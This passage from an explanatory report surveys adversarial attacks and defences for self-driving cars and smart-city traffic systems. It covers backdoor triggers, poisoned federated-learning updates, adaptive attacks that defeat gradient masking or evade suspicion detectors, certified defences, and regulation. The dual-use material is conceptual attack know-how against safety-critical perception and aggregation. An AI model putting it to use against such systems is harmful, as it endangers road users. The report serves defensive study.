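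A trigger can also be the way nearby vehicles move, with no special object or phrase. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the poisoned driving agent behaves unsafely when several cars drive along particular paths.

*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a model that predicts the next frames of a driving video. The attacker adds a rider to four frames and leaves the next four unchanged, so the model learns that such a rider disappears. Checking only the later frames would not reveal the attack, because they are genuine footage.

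### Averaging the updates of many vehicles

In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in parameters, called an update. A server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and sends it back for the next round. With $M$ devices, this gives

$$\omega^{t+1} = \omega^t + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\Delta_k,$$

where $\omega^t$ is the shared model in round $t$ and $\Delta_k$ is the update from device $k$. Recordings stay in the vehicle, which protects privacy and saves bandwidth. Researchers have proposed the method for recognising road conditions, for detecting false vehicle messages and, in *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025), for forecasting the load on mobile-phone networks.

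The server can't inspect the data behind an update, and a plain average gives a single device a lot of influence. Suppose that for one parameter, nine honest vehicles send an update of 1 and a malicious one sends −20. The mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 1 - 20}{10} = -1.1,$$

so one vehicle in ten has reversed the direction of training. The median is 1, and it would still be 1 if the malicious vehicle sent −2,000. Other robust methods include the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, and Krum, which picks the one update that is closest to the others.

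### When an honest district looks like an attacker

Now suppose that one of the nine honest vehicles drives in the only district with icy roads, and its update is 6 instead of 1. The median of all ten updates is still 1. Taking the median removes the influence of the icy-road update along with the attacker's, so the shared model may stay poor at recognising ice in the district where this matters most.

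An attacker can also shift the result without standing out, and has more room to do so when the districts differ more. According to *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025), the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all rely on poisoned updates differing clearly from honest ones. Suppose seven honest vehicles send −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which have a median of 1. If three malicious vehicles each send −2, the median of all ten falls to −0.5, although no update lies outside the honest range. If the honest updates had all been between 0.9 and 1.1, the three attackers couldn't have pushed the median below 0.9.

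The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) warns that defences can reject useful updates from unusual devices and accept malicious ones that resemble them. *GuardFed* (2025) cites an attack that gets past many defences and reduces performance by up to 20%. Differences between devices can also work against the attacker. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes cases where the compromised devices' own data was so unbalanced that robust averaging was more likely to exclude them.

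### Flooded roads labelled as dry

In *FedTrident*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) simulated 100 vehicles jointly training a network to recognise road conditions from real camera images. Thirty were malicious. In one task, they relabelled their images of water-covered roads as dry and left the images themselves unchanged. The table gives the results for one of the six networks tested.

| Method | Water recognised as water | Water classified as dry | Overall accuracy |
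|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 76% | 3% | 86% |
| Plain averaging | 38% | 33% | 80% |
| Trimmed mean | 47% | 27% | 81% |
| Krum | 5% | 69% | 64% |
| FedTrident | 84% | 4% | 85% |

With plain averaging, the attack halved the network's ability to recognise water but lowered overall accuracy by only 6 percentage points. The attack did much more damage with Krum, which favours updates that are close to others. The malicious vehicles all trained towards the same error, so their updates probably resembled each other more than the honest ones did. With more evenly distributed data, the attack's success against plain averaging fell from 33% to 19%.

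FedTrident examines the parameters connected to the two classes that the attack seems to confuse, and sorts the vehicles' updates into two groups. It treats the denser group as malicious and excludes vehicles whose updates repeatedly fall into it. The defence also worked when the attackers changed their target class during training. The tests didn't include attackers who spread out their updates to avoid forming the denser group.

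Controlling 30% of the vehicles would be difficult for an attacker. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, it would mean compromising 1,200, which seems plausible only through something they share, such as a software update. However, the server chose just 20 of the 100 vehicles for each round. By chance, half or more of those 20 would be malicious in about 3% of rounds, or roughly two of the 60 in the test. In those rounds, honest vehicles would not be in the majority, which even the median requires to be reliable.

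An attacker can poison training data without falsifying labels. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that separates genuine vehicle safety messages from false ones. Each compromised vehicle gave 10% of its genuine training messages extreme values typical of false messages but kept the label "genuine". The network learned to treat those values as harmless. As more vehicles were compromised, it accepted false messages with those values more often, while its accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changed.

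The team's defence, which relabels suspicious messages, kept the attack's success low. Among other signs, it checks for near-identical messages, which this attack produces because it writes the same values each time. An attacker who varied the values might be harder to catch.

Some vehicle networks have no central server, and each vehicle averages its model with those of its neighbours. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) reports that false labels in such a network affect vehicles several steps away from the compromised ones. The study poisoned the data of the vehicles whose models had been most accurate, and it acknowledges that a real attacker may not know which vehicles those are.

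### What a signature can establish

A digital signature lets a server check which registered device sent a reading or an update, and whether anyone changed it on the way. This stops outsiders from sending data under the names of made-up sensors. If the server also gives every certified vehicle the same weight, as FedTrident does, an attacker can't gain influence by claiming to have more data.

But a signed reading may be false, as the attack on I-SIG's traffic signals showed. Liu and Papadimitratos assume that malicious vehicles can hold valid certificates, either because their owners have altered the software or because malware has infected it. Similarly, if interference makes a road sensor count a car that isn't there, the wrong count will still carry a valid signature.

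Records of origin are more useful after someone discovers the attack, because the operator can then subtract the malicious device's contribution. In the earlier example, the malicious vehicle contributed −20/10, or −2, to the mean of −1.1. Removing that contribution leaves 0.9, and multiplying by 10/9 to account for the missing vehicle gives 1, the honest average. Over many rounds the correction is only approximate, because honest vehicles have meanwhile trained on the poisoned model. In FedTrident's tests, this step lowered the attack's success rate by a further 2.7 percentage points on average.

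Tracing contributions to a vehicle also conflicts with privacy. Vehicles change their certificates every few minutes or hours so that nobody can track them. FedTrident links a vehicle's updates only within a training run, so an excluded vehicle could join the next run unless the certificate authority revokes its credentials.

As with reports of queues, checking whether a signed report of a dry road is true requires a second source. A federated server usually has no such source, and it can't access the images either. Distinguishing a correctly signed malicious update from an honest one sent by an unusual district is still an unsolved problem.

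## Which defences hold when the attacker knows them?

A defence usually stays in place for months or years after a carmaker or city installs it, and an attacker can use that time to study it. Researchers therefore judge a defence by adaptive attacks, which testers design with full knowledge of how it works. Let $A(d,a)$ be a system's accuracy with defence $d$ under attack $a$. If testers try only one existing attack $a_0$, then

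$$\min_{a} A(d,a) \;\le\; A(d,a_0),$$

so their result can only overestimate the accuracy that remains when the attacker chooses last. A defence that keeps 90% accuracy against three old attacks and 20% against a new one made for it has a robustness of at most 20%.

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, adds that testers should report the budget that an attacker who knows a defence needs to break it. Few defences for self-driving cars and smart cities have been tested against such an attacker. VetTraffic's detector was, and it lost about three quarters of its advantage.

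*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that after many defences were broken, reviewers expect new ones to be almost perfect, while they judge attacks much more leniently. That complaint is fair, and an imperfect defence can still make an attack harder. But a carmaker needs to know how much harder, and only an adaptive test can measure that.

### Why so many published defences failed

PGD needs a useful gradient to find an adversarial example. Some defences make the gradient useless to the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking.

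As a simple case, suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the network processes it. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.521 both become 0.5, so the calculated gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. But a pixel raised to 0.56 would round to 0.6, which might change the output. The attacker can calculate the gradient without the rounding, then check the result with the rounding in place.

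*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found this kind of problem in seven of nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year, and showed how to get round it. The paper distinguishes three causes:

- **Shattered gradients** come from steps such as rounding. The attacker replaces the step with a smooth approximation, much as Cao's team did with the LiDAR grid cells.
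- **Stochastic gradients** come from random changes, such as resizing each image by a random amount. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long calculations, for example when a defence runs a network many times in a row. The attacker rewrites the problem to avoid the long calculation.

*Security Matters* (2018) summarises work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who concluded that the methods they studied for detecting adversarial examples could not withstand well-designed attacks, even from attackers without access to the model.

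According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), one warning sign that a defence may only appear robust is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must have failed for some reason other than the network's robustness.

### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training doesn't depend on hiding the gradient. Yan and Yin give its aim as

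$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the problem the attacker solves, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. The developer runs PGD on each batch of images, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked versions. With ten PGD steps, each adjustment needs about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computing, though the finished network runs at its normal speed.

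The method does not prove that a network is robust, because PGD may miss the worst change to an input. It has still done better in strong tests than most rival defences, and *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* calls it the simplest way to get a measurable improvement.

The main public record of these tests is *RobustBench*, a leaderboard for image classifiers. It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks, and its maintainers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks where AutoAttack may have been too weak. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary networks. The table shows the most robust model in three categories. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

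| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Most robust model, normal images | Same model, attacked images | Best ordinary network, normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Even the leading CIFAR-10 model gets a quarter of the images wrong when an attacker can change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. This ranking is from July 2026, but the newest model on it dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere.

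The last column overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs. When Bunzel compared only networks of identical design, adversarial training lowered normal accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy on normal images depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose the ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets every attacked image wrong. The adversarially trained network is then 5.9 percentage points less accurate on normal images and 75.3 points more accurate on attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 7% of images are attacked. No car meets attacks that often. Adversarial training therefore makes sense on the road only if mistakes caused by an attacker are far more harmful than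 ordinary ones, which is plausible because the attacker chooses when they happen.

Protection also depends on how the attacker changes the image. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard under several norms, reports a worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. A network trained to resist slight changes to every pixel may still be vulnerable to large changes to a few pixels, such as those made by a sticker.

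### What carries over to driving

A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier. It can miss an object, put the bounding box in the wrong place or detect an object that isn't there. Training a detector on an attack that causes one of these errors protects it poorly against the others.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. The driving tasks were detecting stop signs with YOLOv8 and estimating the distance to the car ahead with Supercombo, the network in OpenPilot. The attacks digitally altered recorded images.

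In the table, a positive distance error means the car ahead seems farther away than it is. The distance attack is Auto-PGD, an improved form of PGD, and the stop-sign attack is the fast gradient sign method.

| Defence | Distance error, 0–20 m | Distance error, 60–80 m | Stop-sign detection score | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +34.5 m | +8.5 m | 73% | – |
| Median blur | +25.6 m | +2.2 m | 85% | about 20 ms |
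| Fewer brightness levels | +28.9 m | +0.9 m | 74% | about 20 ms |
| Random resizing and noise | +5.0 m | −21.3 m | 76% | about 20 ms |
| Repair with a diffusion model | +5.0 m | −3.8 m | 98% | 1–2 s |
| Contrastive learning | not tested | not tested | 76–80% | none |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | +5.8 m | +1.5 m | 89% | none |

(A diffusion model is an image generator that here redraws the picture without the attacker's changes. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent different versions of the same picture in similar ways. The range in its row covers networks trained on four other attacks.)

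Adversarial training looks like the best choice for a car. The diffusion model's repairs were about as good or better, but a car at 60 km/h travels 17 to 33 metres in the time each repair takes.

The study doesn't report an adaptive attack on any of these defences, though, and three of them resemble classic cases of gradient masking. Reducing the number of brightness levels rounds the input, random resizing makes the gradient random, and a diffusion model runs a network many times in a row. These three defences could perform far worse against an attacker who accounts for them.

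Chen and colleagues also used a weaker form of adversarial training than the formula above requires. They retrained each network on a fixed set of attacked images (416 stop signs or 9,600 video frames) and did not generate new attacks as the network changed. A network that has learned to resist attacks made against its earlier version may still have new weaknesses.

Training against one attack could make the detector weaker against another. The detector trained only on RP2 stickers scored 41% against the fast gradient sign method, compared with 73% for a detector without this training. Mixed training avoided this problem. It lowered the score against RP2 from 89% to 82%, but the detector found a larger share of the signs.

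The study's Auto-PGD attack on stop signs seems to have gone wrong. The undefended detector still scored 95% under the attack, but only 70% under random noise. An optimised change should do far more damage than random noise of the same size, so either the noise was much larger or the attack didn't suit the detector. The distance results are therefore better evidence than the stop-sign results.

After mixed training, random noise made cars 60 to 80 metres away seem 43 metres closer on average. The researchers take this as a sign that the training harms long-range accuracy. But the other three attacks caused errors below 1.5 metres at that range, so the large error may be specific to noise, and someone should repeat the test before drawing a general conclusion.

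### A guarantee from random noise

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof. Randomised smoothing, the best-known method for large networks, works with any classifier $f$. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

If the most common answer has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other answer at most $p_B$, no change shorter than

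$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter $g(x)$. Length here means Euclidean length, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With only two classes, $p_B = 1-p_A$ and the formula becomes

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16$.

The proof works because a small change to the input only slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the votes can't change. In the example, a change of length 1.0 can cut the winning share from 99% to 63% at worst, and a change of length 1.16 can cut it to 50%, where the guarantee ends. Yan and Yin also give a theorem that no larger radius can be proved from these probabilities alone.

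A developer can't calculate $p_A$ exactly, so it has to be estimated from samples. Showing with 95% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.99 requires the network to give the same answer on 299 noisy copies of the image. The guarantee therefore holds only with high probability, and it takes hundreds of network runs per image.

How much does a radius of 1.16 cover? On a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length $\sqrt{3} = 1.73$, which is already outside it. A 50 by 50 colour patch contains 7,500 values, so it can change the image by up to

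$$\sqrt{50\times 50\times 3} = 86.6.$$

The certificate doesn't cover stickers. Adding more noise wouldn't help, because a radius of 86.6 with the same $p_A$ requires a $\sigma$ of about 37, which would make any image unrecognizable. The certificate has the same problem with false traffic data. If an attacker shifts twelve readings from each of five road sensors by two standard deviations, the change has a length of $2\sqrt{60}$, or about 15.

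### Guarantees against stickers

Certificates for patches assume a limit on how much of the image the attacker can alter, but not on how strongly. PatchCleanser (2022) covers parts of the image in turn and checks whether the model's prediction changes. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to German road signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*.

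The defence first needs a set of square masks placed so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is in the image. For a 5 by 5 pixel patch in a 32 by 32 pixel image, a grid of 36 masks, each 9 by 9 pixels, is enough.

1. Classify the image 36 times, each time under a different mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every possible second mask.
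3. If one of these answers stays the same under every second mask, return it. Otherwise, return the majority's answer.

Before deployment, testers can certify a clean image by checking that the network gives the right answer under every mask and every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are $36 \times 37/2 = 666$ combinations. If all 666 answers are right, no single patch of that size can change the result.

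Wherever the attacker puts the patch, some first mask covers it completely, and the network then gives the right answer whatever the second mask is. A wrong answer can't stay the same under every second mask, because one of those masks covers the patch and restores the right answer. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker designs the patch, so it holds against an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

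With a normally trained ResNet-50 network, the method certified only 4.8% of the road-sign test images. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Saxena and colleagues then trained the network on images covered by pairs of the same masks, especially near the centre. This raised the certified rate to 60.0%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

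In tests with real patch attacks, the defended network classified 85.7% of the attacked images correctly, but those patches were computed against the network without its defence. An adaptive attacker could lower that accuracy, though not below the certified 60.0%. Accuracy on these images under the strongest attack therefore lies between the two figures, and an operator who wants to be safe should plan with the lower one.

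Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *CertMask* that PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the picture. They report 75.5% for their own method, which needs only one round of masks. They prove that six masks cover every possible patch, but not that the voting rule always picks the right answer. An attacker who got exactly six of the other masked copies to agree on a wrong answer would create a tie that the rule doesn't resolve, so the 75.5% is not yet as trustworthy as the 62.1%.

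All these certificates cover only one patch of limited size. If a 60 cm wide sign fills the image, the 5-pixel patch is about 9 cm across. RP2 used several stickers, and a DiffSign poster is an entire false sign, so the guarantee covers neither. The tests also used images already cropped to the sign.

Speed is another obstacle. If each network run takes 2 milliseconds, 36 runs one after another take 72 milliseconds, but 666 take 1.3 seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 22 metres. Running many copies in parallel would help but would require a more powerful computer.

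Testers issue the certificate for a clean image, but a car on the road can't check whether its camera image is clean. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking methods can never certify an image after a patch has changed the network's answer. PatchCleanser may still return the right answer, but it gives the planner no confirmation that the answer is reliable.

MRCert checks whether predictions agree under up to four masks, and it can also certify some attacked images. On ImageNet with a 16-pixel patch, it certifies 35.1% of attacked images. A set of 36 masks has more than 66,000 combinations of up to four, so a car would need a much faster way to check them.

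Masking could also work for city sensors, although none of these studies tried it. A signal controller with eight lanes could leave out the data from one or two lanes at a time, which takes only 36 quick calculations. But if each lane has just one source of data, leaving out the lane with the longest queue will usually change the decision, just as hiding the digits on a sign changes the speed limit the network reads. Each lane would need three independent sources, so that one remains when the controller ignores two. That makes 24 sources and 300 combinations, which a small network could probably handle, although installing the extra sensors would cost more than the computing.

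### Checks across sensors, time and physics

Runtime checks look for false inputs while the system is in use. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) reviews several kinds. VisionGuard compares data from different sensors, and PhySense checks whether objects move in physically possible ways. Time-Travel compares a road sign with older street photographs of the same place. According to the review, it detected every recent adversarial sign in its tests.

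An attacker who knows such a check can include it in the optimisation. If $s$ is the suspicion score, the attacker maximises

$$L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big) - \lambda\,s(x+\delta)$$

and looks for a change that fools the network without raising the score. This works best when the check uses the same data as the network. A check on separate data forces the attacker to falsify that as well. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign can't change last year's photograph of it, though the city may have replaced the sign since then, and Time-Travel would have to tell the two cases apart. The inertial check against false LiDAR positions gets its strength from the same separation.

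False alarms limit every check. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of images sounds accurate, but at ten images a second it produces

$$10 \times 3{,}600 \times 0.001 = 36$$

false alarms an hour. If a car met one real attack every 10,000 hours, there would be 360,000 false alarms for each one. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, all driving at once, a false alarm would occur 40 times a second.

Waiting for several alarms in a row would greatly reduce false alarms if errors were independent. Three false alarms in a row would then happen about once in 28,000 hours, and waiting for three would take 0.3 seconds. In practice the reduction will be smaller, because low sun or a dirty lens lasts much longer than 0.3 seconds and causes false alarms in clusters.

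False alarms are easier to handle in a city's traffic system than in a car. A network of 325 road sensors with five-minute readings produces 93,600 readings a day, so the same 0.1% error rate means about 94 false alarms a day, or four an hour. Staff at a traffic centre could check a camera each time, whereas a car has to decide for itself within a second or so.

### What to do after an alarm

The system needs a fallback for inputs it flags as unreliable. For a car, the least disruptive option is to ignore the suspect sensor and continue with the others. For vehicles such as drones, SpecGuard similarly uses the remaining information to estimate a usable control command. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues cite a 92% recovery rate after sensor spoofing, with about 15% more computation.

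The next option is to slow down. Under hard braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 23 metres to stop from 60 km/h but less than 6 metres from 30 km/h, so halving the speed compensates for much of the lost perception. On a motorway, however, slowing suddenly is itself dangerous. A full stop is the last resort, and passengers would not accept a car that stopped for each of 36 false alarms an hour.

A fallback also gives attackers a new target. If the car stops whenever its detector finds a suspicious pattern, the attacker no longer has to fool the main network. Any printed pattern that triggers the detector will stop every car that runs the same software. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list a related attack, called semantic denial of service, in which a harmless object makes the planning software so cautious that the car stops or takes a detour. The false LiDAR wall that stopped the Autoware vehicle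 had the same effect.

Traffic lights can have this problem too. At the Cologne junction, the fixed timetable caused longer waits than false reports from one approach road did. If a detector had switched the lights to that timetable at the first false report, an attacker could have caused more delay by triggering the detector than by evading it.

A safer design limits what any single alarm can do. A car can slow down in steps as evidence accumulates. A signal controller can ignore reports only from the approach where they are doubtful, or guarantee every approach a green light within a fixed time regardless of the data. The guarantee doesn't require a detector, so an attacker has no alarm to set off.

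### Scoring thirty defences

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues also scored 30 defences on how well they fit the practical needs of cars, drones and robots. Each defence gets between 0 and 1 for real-time response $R$, adaptability to new attacks $A$, interpretability $I$ and efficiency $E$. The overall score is

$$\frac{R+A+I+E}{4}\times 5,$$

which they round to the nearest half. Only one defence reached 5.0, a method that finds suspicious patches and fills them in from their surroundings. PatchCleanser got 4.5. Purifying images with a diffusion model got 2, mainly because it needs 2.3 seconds per image and a lot of memory.

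The review is right that speed and efficiency matter, since a defence that takes seconds is useless to a moving car. But none of the four criteria covers whether anyone tested the defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to defeat it. "Adaptability" covers only attacks that are new to the defence. Because the score is an average, a defence that is fast, efficient and easy to explain could still get 3.75 before rounding even if it stopped no new attacks.

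PatchCleanser's score is also based on a mistake. The review gives it full marks for adaptability, citing "83.9% certified" accuracy. In Lyu and colleagues' results, 83.9% is its accuracy on clean ImageNet images with the 2% patch setting, and its certified accuracy is 62.1%. Elsewhere, the review rates certified defences low on adaptability because their guarantees hold only within a stated budget. PatchCleanser's total score would be 3.5 if it received a quarter of a point for adaptability instead of a full point.

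It would make more sense to compare speed and cost only among defences that pass an adaptive test. The table below compares the main families of defences on that basis.

| Defence | What it guarantees | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Nothing proven, but good results against small changes in strong tests | Lower normal accuracy and roughly ten times the training | Attacks unlike those in training |
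| Cleaning the image | Nothing | About 20 ms to 2 s per image | Attackers who allow for the cleaning |
| Randomised smoothing | No change within a small radius alters the answer, with high probability | Hundreds of runs per image | Stickers and false sensor readings |
| Masking | No single patch up to a stated size alters the answer on certified images | Up to 666 runs per image | Larger or multiple patches, and the 40% of signs without a certificate |
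| Checks against other data | Usually nothing proven, but the attacker may have to falsify a second source | Extra sensors and false alarms | Falsehoods that agree with each other, and abuse of the fallback |

Pulse fingerprinting in LiDARs and robust averaging in federated learning resemble the last row, since both make an attack harder without ruling it out.

The defence families protect against different things, so a car could reasonably combine them. It might use an adversarially trained detector, check it against a second sensor and slow down when the two disagree. The combination would still need its own adaptive test, because an attacker needs only one way through the whole system, and that may be the fallback of slowing down. Researchers do not yet know how to prove, for a complete car or junction, that no realistic attack can cause a crash and that no cheap attack can stop traffic.

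## What do laws and standards require?

None of the main laws and standards for self-driving cars and smart cities requires a product to pass a fixed test with adversarial examples. Some require makers to manage the risk of deceptive inputs but let them choose the tests. The table shows the requirements as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Does it cover deceptive inputs? | Who must prove it, and how? | Status |
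|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 (vehicle cybersecurity) | Lists false messages and sensor interference; other risks depend on the maker's assessment | The maker, with document checks and sample tests by an authority | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 (automated driving) | Only as part of a general duty to show safety | The maker, with a safety case | Adopted June 2026 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (cybersecurity) | If the maker's threat analysis includes them | The maker | Voluntary |
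| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 (safety) | Mainly accidental ones | The maker | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Names adversarial examples and poisoning | The provider, with no set test | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest, and not directly to cars |
| NIST taxonomy | Describes them in detail | Nobody | Voluntary |

### What Regulation 155 covers

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the current text of the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rule. *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the car-security company VicOne, says the rule has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

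Approval has two steps. An authority first audits how the manufacturer manages cyber risks and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It then assesses each type of vehicle. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022), for example, has separate procedures and report templates for each step.

Annex 5 of the Regulation lists threats that every maker must consider. They include false messages from other vehicles, false satellite signals, interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. For the last, the annex gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a site that tracks vehicle rules, records an amendment, effective from January 2024, that improved the explanations of spoofing threats. The current list has no entry for an altered road sign or any other input designed to fool a neural network.

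A maker can't ignore such inputs because the list omits them. It must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that includes "any other relevant risk", and protect the vehicle against the risks it finds. Attacks on sign recognition have been published for years, so printed patterns are hard to dismiss as irrelevant. The Regulation's definition of a threat is broad enough to include a poster, since it covers any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system or a person. This weakens an argument a maker might still make, that a poster isn't a cyber threat because the Regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components.

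Some of the countermeasures listed in Annex 5 don't suit the attacks they are meant to stop. For sensor interference, the annex requires security controls on systems with remote access, which don't stop a roadside laser. For false messages, it requires the vehicle to verify authenticity and integrity, but a vehicle with a valid certificate can sign a false message, as the attack on I-SIG's traffic signals showed. Another entry suggests comparing data from different sources, which is closer to what the research supports. If a listed measure isn't sufficient, the maker must find another.

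The authority must also test a vehicle, but only to verify that the maker has implemented the measures it documented. It tests by sampling, with a focus on the risks that the assessment rated as high. If the maker rated printed patterns as a low risk, the authority may never test the vehicle against them.

### Standards for accidents and standards for attacks

Vehicle makers widely use ISO/SAE 21434 to comply with Regulation 155, but the Regulation doesn't require it. A footnote in the Regulation lists ISO/SAE 21434, ISO 26262 and an early version of ISO 21448 as examples of what approval staff should know.

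The three standards cover different causes of harm. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a short circuit or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera works as designed but low sun hides a pedestrian. It excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks. Under it, the manufacturer rates how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is, based on the time, expertise and equipment needed. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the safety work to AI components and their wrong outputs.

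The difference between accident and intent matters most for rare inputs. In simplified form, an accident analysis calculates

$$\text{risk} = \text{frequency of the condition} \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{condition}) \times \text{harm}.$$

Suppose a pattern always hides a stop sign from self-driving cars, but dirt or graffiti produces it by chance only once in a trillion encounters with a sign. A fleet that passes a billion signs a year would meet it about once every 1,000 years, so a safety engineer could reasonably ignore it. But an attacker can print the pattern today and put it up at a junction that 200 of the cars pass every day.

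Attacks don't occur at a steady rate, so ISO/SAE 21434 uses the feasibility of an attack instead of its frequency. But a feasibility rating can go out of date as soon as someone publishes a working attack pattern.

A printed pattern that makes a car miss a sign can go untested even when the safety and security teams each follow their own standard. The safety team may regard the pattern as an attack, since the car has no fault, and leave it to the security team. But the security team may treat the missed sign as a perception problem because nobody has broken into the car's electronics.

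### The new rules for driverless cars

UNECE adopted the new UN rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). New UN Regulations usually enter into force about six months after adoption, so Regulation 185 will probably do so in early 2027.

The maker must show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk, using a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel set of rules open to countries without type approval. It lists three kinds of testing (simulation, test track and real roads) and a duty to monitor and report on the cars after they enter service. Such tests can show how a car copes with traffic, but they reveal little about deception unless the scenarios include it. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving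 Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" and says they don't definitively validate the technology.

The United States has no type approval. Makers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls. GlobalAutoRegs reports that at a UN meeting in January 2026, the US representative said the country intended to publish the draft of the parallel rules for public comment. China's representative said its national regulation builds on the same draft and adds more detailed provisions. China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

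### The law that names adversarial examples

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The maker's measures must address data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples "where appropriate".

The article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure robustness, but it sets no perturbation budget, success rate or test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and offers its analysis as a basis for such standards.

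The wording is oddly stricter for attacks than for accidents. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but simply "resilient" to attacks. No known defence can fully achieve this, though the next sentence softens the requirement by calling for solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act doesn't apply directly to type-approved cars. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies only a handful of the Act's articles to products under certain older laws, including those on vehicle approval, and Article 15 isn't one of them. But the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under vehicle law, so protection against adversarial examples could still become a legal requirement for cars. Member states may also allow real-world tests that check such products against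 Articles 8 to 15.

### Which city systems count as high-risk?

For cities, the Act's high-risk list covers AI "safety components" in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The July amendment narrowed this term to components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A system used only for efficiency or performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

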